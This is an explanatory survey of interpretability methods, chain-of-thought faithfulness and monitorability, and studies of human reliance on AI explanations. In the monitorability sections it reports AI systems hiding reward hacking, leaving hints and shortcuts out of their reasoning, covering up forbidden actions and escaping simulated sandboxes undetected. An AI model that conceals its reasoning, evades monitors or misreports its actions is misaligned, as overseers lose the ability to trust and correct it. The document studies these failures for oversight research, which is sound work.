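Researchers who look inside a model may want to know three different things: whether two things occur together, whether changing one changes the other, and whether changing it would have altered the result in one particular case. Suppose a probe can predict a refund agent's refusals from the activations in one layer. This shows only that the activations and refusals occur together, since something in an earlier layer could cause both. If a researcher changes the activations and the agent refuses more often, the change caused the extra refusals. But the agent's ordinary refusals may have a different cause, and the same change may not work on new kinds of request. A customer who asks "Would I have got my refund if I had been politer?" is asking about a single case,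 and researchers can't answer that from averages over many conversations.

### Testing methods on untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to predict the people's emotions. The analysis had tested so many places that some matched by chance.

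Researchers can test interpretability methods in a similar way by applying them to a network with random parameters. Such a network has learned nothing, so a method that seems to find learned concepts in it must be detecting something else. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, made this test well known in 2018. Saliency maps are attributions that highlight the important pixels in an image. As the team randomised more and more layers of trained image classifiers, some popular methods kept producing similar maps. Those maps looked convincing because they followed the edges of objects, but they revealed little about the classifier. Other methods, including plain gradients, passed the test.

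Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran the test on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the parameters with random numbers that had the same average and spread. A separate language model described 100 directions from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge which words in a text would activate the direction. In many cases, especially with the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random network as for the trained one.

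This is possible because a random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a direction for a particular word even if the network has learned nothing about its meaning. When the researchers gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance.

The directions did differ in how many words they responded to. In trained networks, directions in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random networks they stayed tied to one or a few words. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a good average score can't show that autoencoders have found something the model learned, not that they find nothing in trained models.

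Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the network it was meant to explain. In one version they fixed its directions at random values, and in another they fixed the part that decides when each direction is active. In a less strict version, the directions could change, but only within a limited angle of their random starting points. The table compares the reported scores for these restricted autoencoders with those for fully trained ones.

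| Measure | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few directions | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The softer version lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room for a lot of learning. But if the usual scores measured how well an autoencoder had found a model's real concepts, restrictions like these should have lowered those scores much more.

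### A statistical test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to *B* randomised copies. If *k* of the copies score at least as well as the trained network, the *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The test is therefore practical even for large models, especially if the researcher randomises only part of the network.

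The paper applies the test to probes. In one experiment, probes used BERT's activations to predict whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. When the probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only those on the middle layers did better than probes on the randomised copies.

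Another experiment used a different model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's initial codes for the tokens already explained about 45% of the variation. Passing these codes through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, and the final layers of the trained model did significantly better than that. This is evidence that the model had learned some geography beyond what the initial codes contained, but comparing it with guessing would have greatly exaggerated how much its later layers added.

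The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail. It may be unstable, so that a new sample of data or a new random seed gives a different explanation. Even the best explanation of the permitted type may fit the network badly. Several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. Finally, a researcher may measure one thing and make a claim about another, for example by showing that a probe can detect insurance and concluding that the refund agent takes insurance into account. Ordinary statistics can reveal unstable explanations, and tests on random networks expose many claims that don't match what was measured. Neither method is enough when several explanations fit equally well, which the paper considers the deepest problem.

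### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how serious this problem can be in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, had learned "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to calculate this. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also check separately whether only the left input is 1 and whether only the right input is 1, then give 1 if either is true.

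The researchers tried removing every combination of neurons and connections and found 85 smaller circuits that still gave all the right answers. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical step, such as "and" or "or", that matched its activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two ways of calculating "exclusive or" and looking for neurons that could represent the steps. A match counted only if changing those neurons always had the effect expected from the calculation. Both calculations passed this strict test, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network. Most of these explanations contradict one another, yet each fully meets its method's standard, so the explanation is not identifiable in the statistical sense.

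When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of interpretations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but didn't eliminate the problem.

These networks are tiny compared with a language model, so the counts are a poor guide to how many explanations a language model would have, and nobody could search a large network exhaustively to find out. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. There is no obvious reason for the problem to disappear as networks grow.

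Redundancy is one cause. Suppose the refund agent's network registers a lack of insurance in two places, A and B, and refuses a refund if either is active. A common test of a circuit is to switch off everything else and check whether the behaviour remains. A alone, B alone, and A and B together all pass this test. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between A and B, because they are the same size.

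A further experiment can separate these explanations. If A alone were responsible, switching off only A would stop the refusals. They continue because B is still active. Switching off only B rules out B alone in the same way, which leaves A and B together. *The Dead Salmons* gives a proof for an equivalent example, but also warns that researchers may not know in advance which experiments will separate the explanations in a real network, where a backup might become active only in certain situations.

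### Planting the answer in advance

When there is no known right answer to check a method against, researchers can build one into the data or the model. Korznikov and colleagues did this for autoencoders by generating artificial activations, each the sum of about 20 directions from a known list of 3,200. They configured four designs of autoencoder with the total number of directions and the number to expect in each activation, two numbers that nobody knows for a real model.

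When all directions were equally common, a design called TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Another design, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions, even though it explained about 67% of the variation in the activations. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7–9%, almost all of them common.

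Real concepts aren't random, independent directions, so these percentages may not apply to language models. But the experiment shows that an autoencoder can approximate activations well without finding the directions that produced them. The bias towards common directions is also a safety concern. An airline would most want to know about a direction that is active in one conversation in 100,000 and leads to a forbidden refund, but an autoencoder is most likely to miss rare directions like this.

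Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, used planted answers to test nine attribution methods. They trained a classifier on silhouettes of cartoon birds, then removed one part at a time, such as the wings, to measure how much each mattered to the classifier. The training data included birds with missing parts, so the classifier had already seen such images. They also converted the outlines into time series, and trained another model on tables with three numbers per row. The scores below measure the overlap between a method's answer and the measured importance, with 1 for a perfect match.

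| Data | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|
| Bird silhouettes | 0.38 (DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients) | 0.29 (LIME) |
| Time series | 0.52 (RISE) | 0.01 (KernelSHAP) |
| Tables | 0.98 (Gradient) | 0.56 (LIME) |

No method did well on all three. The near-perfect result for tables is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers defined importance there as the change in output when a number falls by one-hundredth of its range. That is almost the definition of a gradient. Integrated Gradients scored only 0.64 on the same tables, but it compares each number with zero, so it answers a different question. Part of the disagreement between attribution methods therefore comes from different meanings of "important", and an airline would need to choose one before it could say which method was right. (The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues limits some of these methods even when they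 work exactly as designed.)

A more realistic test plants a trait in a whole language model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score AI answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its parameters and training data discovered the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

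Sparse autoencoders helped the successful teams, but searching the training data helped too, so the result doesn't show how much looking inside the model contributed. Four teams are also too few for a reliable success rate. Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the task to AI agents, which are cheaper to run many times. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Today's agents would probably do better. But an airline that rents its model would normally have only the kind of access the unsuccessful team had.

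### Comparing methods with simpler alternatives

Some researchers care more about whether an explanation helps with a practical task than whether it is true. For that purpose, an interpretability method should be compared with the best simple method for the same task. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison. For steering a model towards a chosen concept, writing the request in the prompt worked better than any method that changed the activations. For detecting a concept, simple methods such as comparing average activations with and without the concept beat sparse autoencoders. The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also found that ordinary probes detected harmful requests better than probes based on autoencoder directions, particularly for kinds of request that weren't in the training data.

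These results are bad for autoencoders but good for probes, which also look inside the model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes another success, a model that had to predict medical concepts chosen by experts before it judged knee arthritis from X-rays. Its final judgements improved significantly when experts corrected those concepts. This worked because the designers built the concepts into the model, which requires expert labels for each new task. The paper also describes a direction for refusing requests, which researchers found in chat conversations but which didn't carry over to ordinary web text. An airline that used such a direction to monitor its agent would need to test it on the text its customers send.

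*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and seven colleagues, December 2025) describes how the DeepMind team changed its priorities over the preceding year. The team now chooses practical safety problems and measures its progress on them, instead of trying to reverse-engineer networks in full.

### Evidence that networks are more readable than they seemed

Recent work has challenged the belief that individual neurons mix too many unrelated concepts to be understood. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026)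 reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

If this holds for other models, researchers may not need an autoencoder's list of directions and could avoid the errors that come with it. Neurons are also fixed parts of the network, so two research teams would be studying the same components. But a neuron that never contributes two concepts at once could still contribute different ones at different times. Knowing what each neuron responds to also doesn't explain how millions of them combine to produce a decision. Redundant circuits would remain a problem even if every neuron had a clear meaning.

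*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the complaint that findings about a network often rest on a few examples. It uses formal verification to prove that a component behaves the same way for every small change to an input. The paper studies attention heads in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. These components determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. Previous research had given two heads the same label because both seemed to detect repeated names. The method proved that one head's main focus stayed the same under tiny changes in all 60 test sentences, but it could prove this for the other head in only one sentence.

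An ordinary check would have found part of this gap of 98 percentage points. On the unchanged sentences, the less stable head focused on the expected word in 36 of 60 cases, compared with 60 of 60 for the other. A head may also be stable even if the method fails to prove it. The changes were only a few per cent of the size needed to turn one token into another, so the proofs don't cover even one different sentence. The method can expose a fragile finding, but it can't yet show that a finding holds for the variety of messages an airline receives.

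### Explanations that only need to predict and steer

One response to these problems is that an explanation doesn't have to be the only true one. Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. On this view, an explanation of a network is good if it predicts what the network will do and lets people change it. *The Dead Salmons* supports a version of this position in which researchers state beforehand which questions an explanation must answer, then report every explanation that answers them equally well.

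The argument is convincing when people can test the predictions that matter. If a probe reliably detects that the refund agent is about to pay a forbidden refund, the airline can use it without knowing which circuit is responsible. A tester can likewise check the agent's explainability requirement without looking inside the model.

The argument is weaker for situations that nobody has tested. Two explanations can fit every request tested so far but lead to different predictions for a new kind of request. One explanation for a refusal might be that the customer lacked insurance, and another that the customer sounded angry. If every angry customer in the test also lacked insurance, the airline can't tell whether an angry customer with insurance would be refused. It can test that case, but only once someone thinks of it. Much of the appeal of looking inside a model was the hope of finding such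 problems before anyone had thought of them.

Anthropic, which for years had the most ambitious programme of this kind, has also moved towards practical uses. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Full understanding has proved difficult to reach, and the team now focuses on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

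This is partly because the need has become more urgent. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. Newer models can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which does this much better than earlier Claude models.

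Translating activations into text has been more successful than trying to explain a network completely. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor is easier to assess than a full account of a network, because testers can plant bad behaviour and count how often the monitor misses it or raises a false alarm. Those counts apply only to the kinds of behaviour testers thought to plant.

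## Experiments on the reasons models write down

Tools that translate activations into text need access to the model's parameters, but anyone can read what a model writes. Many models write intermediate text, known as written reasoning or chain of thought, before they answer. Before refusing a refund, the agent might write "Booked three days ago, so the 24-hour rule doesn't apply. Economy fare, no insurance. Not eligible." If this text accurately described how the agent decided, the airline would have an explanation of every decision with almost no extra work.

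### Why written reasoning may not explain the answer

A model writes its reasoning one token at a time, just like its answer, and nothing in that process checks the reasoning against the model's activations. Training usually rewards a correct final answer regardless of the reasoning. The model has also learned from human writing, in which people often give respectable reasons for decisions they made on other grounds.

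Unlike an explanation written afterwards, reasoning that a model writes before its answer can affect that answer, because the model uses the text when calculating it. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested this effect by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. On some tasks the answer often changed. On others it hardly ever did, which suggests that the model would have reached the same answer to those tasks without the text.

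Some of a model's calculations never appear in the text it writes. In 2025 Anthropic researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One group of components estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one.

### The hint test

The standard test of faithfulness adds a hint that changes the model's answer, then checks whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced it in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 kinds of reasoning problem. In one version, the user suggested an answer. In another, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A). The hints lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations for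 answers that matched the hint, and only one mentioned it.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 on newer models that reason at length. They used six kinds of hint, including a suggestion from the user and an answer in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned using it an average of 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

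To try this on the refund agent, a tester could take 1,000 requests that the policy forbids and run each one with and without the sentence "Your colleague on the phone said this would be fine." Suppose the agent pays 20 refunds without the sentence and 220 with it. If the sentence never prevents a refund, it caused about 200 of them. Suppose also that the written reasoning lists the colleague's promise as a reason for the refund in 50 of the 220 cases. The reasoning then includes the real cause for at most about 25% of the refunds that the sentence caused (50 out of 200). The tester has to read each mention carefully, because "the customer says a colleague agreed, but I must follow the policy" mentions the promise without relying on it.

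The check in the agent's explainability requirement changes the facts that the agent cites. The hint test complements it by changing something that shouldn't matter.

A low acknowledgement rate shows that the reasoning leaves out important causes. A high rate is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because it covers only the hints that testers thought to plant. A high rate may also not carry over to real customers if the model recognises that it is being tested.

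### Reasoning that reveals a problem without explaining it

The text can help a reader predict the model's behaviour or catch a problem even if it doesn't describe the true cause of an answer. Suppose the agent gives customers refunds because they are persistent, then writes that they "described a health problem", although they didn't. The stated reason is false, but anyone who compares it with the conversation will notice the bad refund. Conversely, "I applied the cancellation policy" may be true without revealing that the agent misread a date.

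*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how useful a model's written reasoning is to a monitor, which is usually another language model. Some of its tests change the input, as the hint test does, but check whether the monitor can detect the effect instead of whether the model acknowledges it. Others measure how well the monitor can tell how the model solved a problem, or whether the model's output has a particular property, such as a security flaw. The score is the share of problem cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of harmless cases that it clears. A monitor that flagged 75% of the refund agent's hint-driven refunds and cleared 90% of the others would score 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. One that flagged everything would score 0, and one that decided each case by coin toss would score about 0.25.

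Monitors that could read the reasoning did better than those that saw only the model's actions, and longer reasoning was usually more informative. These results are compatible with the low acknowledgement rates in the hint test, because a monitor can use a suspicious step or a false statement as evidence even when the model never mentions what caused its behavior.

Random variation between runs can hide the effect of the change in such tests. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), the same team released a filter that makes the estimates less sensitive to these cases.

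The best argument that written reasoning can be informative is that models can't do some tasks without it. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, from bottom to top. It can use stored results from earlier tokens, but a result from the top layer can ordinarily return to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back. If a task takes more consecutive steps than the layers can carry out, the model therefore has to write down some intermediate results to complete it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a promising but imperfect and fragile opportunity for oversight.

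Experiments support the argument. In tests on eleven models, described in Dhoot's *Where does hint following and concealment arise*, the models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but wrote out the calculation when a hint required one. This confirmed an earlier finding by Emmons and colleagues. METR also found in 2025 that when a hint was too complicated to use without reasoning, the reasoning almost always revealed that the model had used it. The low disclosure rates in the original hint tests may therefore be a poor guide to harder tasks, because a model can use a suggested answer without any working.

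Suppose the refund agent has to work out a partial refund for a family of four who paid for a five-flight trip in two currencies. If it uses the wrong exchange rate, it will probably write down a wrong subtotal that a reader can find. But the argument doesn't apply to every influence on the decision. The agent can be more generous to polite customers without a long calculation, so it doesn't need to write that down. The text also only has to be useful to the model, so it could become hard for people to read.

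### Hard problems solved without visible working

The argument from necessity weakens as models learn to do more without writing. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve with no written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's account of the findings, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The previous best was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, not how long the models took.

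Mathematics and refund policy need different skills, so the airline can't apply the 40-minute figure directly. But a trained employee can usually decide in a few minutes whether a cancellation qualifies for a refund. An agent based on such a model may not need to write anything down to make that decision, so the agent's written reasoning may not reveal every mistake.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, links the ability to reason without writing to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They found that models with lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, were better at reasoning without writing. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one-eighth would have a perplexity of 8. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved this ability. In *Hillclimbing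 perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collected further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and this ability, and urged all leading developers to publish measurements of both.

Pretraining is designed to lower perplexity, so if this relationship continues, ordinary progress will make written reasoning less necessary even if developers make no mistakes. The correlation doesn't isolate the effect of perplexity, because better models also differ in size and design. A model may also write out its reasoning even when it could solve the problem without doing so, which is one reason Wang and colleagues call their measurements imperfect proxies for what a monitor could detect.

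Their other proxy is controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about what its written reasoning should include. In March 2026 OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at this, and took that as a good sign for monitoring. Larger models were somewhat better, but controllability fell quickly with further training after pretraining and with longer reasoning. By November, Wang and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase it. AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only explicit instructions, so its results don't show how often models omit things in ordinary use.

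Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro had higher controllability than any later model. Nobody knew this when Gemini 3.1 Pro was released, because the benchmark that measures controllability didn't exist yet.

If reasoning becomes less informative, monitors will have to rely more on actions, but AISI found that this was becoming harder too. It told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a program can do. The monitor had access only to the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complex actions. AISI tested a pre-release version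 of the model with its safeguards off.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. OpenAI found a similar decline in its tests of GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models, according to a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

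### An accidental penalty on written reasoning

Training can also make reasoning less informative if it penalises what a model writes. In October 2026 Google described a case in which a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways to get a high score without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which reports that words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

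If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, the figures imply the following changes for every 100 shortcuts at the start.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen by about 10%. Shortcut-related words fell much more, which suggests that the model also used fewer of them when it did mention a shortcut. Someone who counted those words would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half, when they had increased by about a quarter.

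Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty did not apply to the reasoning. In that second run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is good evidence that penalizing the reasoning caused the fall in mentions, because other effects of training should have appeared in both runs.

The comparison can't show how large the effect would be in other models, because the penalised run was small and wasn't part of any production model. Chance differences between the two runs could also account for some of the gap. The researchers could count only the shortcuts they detected, so the true number of unmentioned ones may be higher. Training may have just made certain words less likely, so the figures don't show that the model intended to conceal anything. Even before the penalty had much effect, the model left out about one shortcut in nine, so leaving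 reasoning unpenalised doesn't guarantee that it is complete.

OpenAI also accidentally graded the written reasoning of several models. It found no clear reduction in how well monitors could use that reasoning, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for repeatedly making this mistake. The harm may depend on how strong the penalty is and how long it lasts, and these cases don't establish how much of a penalty is safe.

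A model may learn to leave things out of its reasoning even when only its final output is penalised. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments in simple artificial settings where a model penalised for mentioning a form of cheating in its output also stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. Ordinary training that discourages certain statements to users could have the same effect, although nobody has shown how strong it is in large commercial models.

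Training could also make reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning for its mutual information with the output, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. If the refund agent approves half of all requests, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty about each decision. If the reasoning lets the reader predict every decision with 90% confidence, and 90% of those predictions are right, 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning provides 0.53 bits.

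This training made monitoring easier for all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models the researchers hadn't altered. But mutual information measures how well the reasoning predicts the response, not whether the reasoning is faithful. Reasoning that consisted only of "I will refuse" would predict the refund agent's decision perfectly without giving the customer any reason for it.

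## Studies of people who use explanations

An airline might have staff read the refund agent's explanations before they approve its decisions. Even faithful explanations help only if staff decide better with them than without them. Researchers have tested whether explanations improve people's decisions in many experiments, and a common finding is that they make people follow an AI system more often, including when it is wrong.

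### How the experiments work

In the usual design, one group makes decisions alone, a second gets an AI system's advice, and a third gets the advice with an explanation. Researchers compare how often each group decides correctly and, above all, how often people reject wrong advice. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting an AI system's output when it is incorrect, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate.

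Overall accuracy can hide over-reliance. Suppose the refund agent is right in 90% of cases, and staff who see only its decisions accept 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. They decide correctly in 77% of cases (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5). If explanations raise the two acceptance rates to 90% and 70%, staff decide correctly in 84% of cases, even though they catch fewer of the agent's mistakes. Both results are below the 90% the airline would get by using the agent without staff review.

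Experimenters often make the AI wrong in 40–50% of cases so that they can observe enough errors. Staff who see one mistake in a thousand cases may be less watchful, so over-reliance could be worse in practice.

### Clinicians who saw biased predictions

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested explanations on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw two cases without AI and six with AI predictions, three of them from deliberately biased models. One such model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest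 X-ray that each prediction relied on.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how the predictions changed it.

| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps could have exposed the bias, because they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80 (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). But clinicians who saw them did only 2.3 points better with the biased models, a difference that chance could explain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the heatmaps may have helped somewhat, but probably not enough to cancel the harm from the bias.

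Even when the AI is good, an explanation may help people little beyond the prediction itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but that further increase wasn't statistically significant.

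### Results pooled across experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences in standard deviations so that tasks scored in different ways could be compared. People with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

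Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone got 81% right, the AI got 73%, and people with AI help got 90%. In the same researchers' experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right, the AI got 73%, and people with AI help got 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, an airline can't expect reviewers to improve an agent that already knows the policy better than they do.

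The same team's update covers only generative AI, which includes language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People helped by AI again did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This time, though, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI's output came with an explanation.

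People could over-rely on the AI and still show this gain, because anything that makes them follow a good AI more often raises their scores. The explanations also may not have caused the gain, since the experiments that included them may have differed from the others in other ways.

### Explanations written by language models

Two recent experiments measured people's acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults hard factual questions with answers from an invented assistant. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems too hard for most of them, with 25 people in each condition.

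| Experiment | What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| | Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| | Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| | Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| | The model's written reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| | Arguments for the answer | 74% | 58% |
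| | Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links to sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. People accepted many wrong answers partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.

In a study by Palod and colleagues, written reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. These figures don't support their conclusion that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is correct. Giving arguments on both sides looks promising, because it was the only format that raised acceptance of right answers and clearly lowered it for wrong ones. But each condition had only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a gap of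 seven points.

The participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said it did for 83% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards, but for only 56.5% of the reasoning the answering model had produced. An airline therefore can't use customers' satisfaction with explanations as evidence that the explanations are faithful.

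More persuasive writing doesn't seem to help either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Compared with showing only the AI's prediction, adding explanations in three styles, from neutral to extremely persuasive, made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation, but a follow-up analysis suggested that their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones.

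### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Explanations have helped when they made checking an answer easier than working it out. In 2023 Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes. An AI suggested an exit, and its explanation highlighted a path. In difficult mazes, following the highlighted path was much easier than solving the maze, and the explanation reduced over-reliance on the AI. In easy mazes the explanation made no difference.

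In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast between visual and verbal tasks. On visual puzzles, written explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. On logic questions from the US law-school admission test, people got 48.5% right when they saw only the AI's answer and 72.5% when they also saw its explanation. People who saw explanations did better than the AI, which got 60% of these questions right.

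A likely reason is that readers can check each step of a verbal argument against the question. But explanations by human experts brought accuracy only to 55.5%, so a verbal task doesn't guarantee a large benefit. Even with the AI's explanations, people corrected fewer than half of its mistakes. Each condition had only 20 people.

Kim and colleagues found that a visible contradiction in an explanation can also help people reject wrong answers. One explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction like this, compared with 83% when it was consistent.

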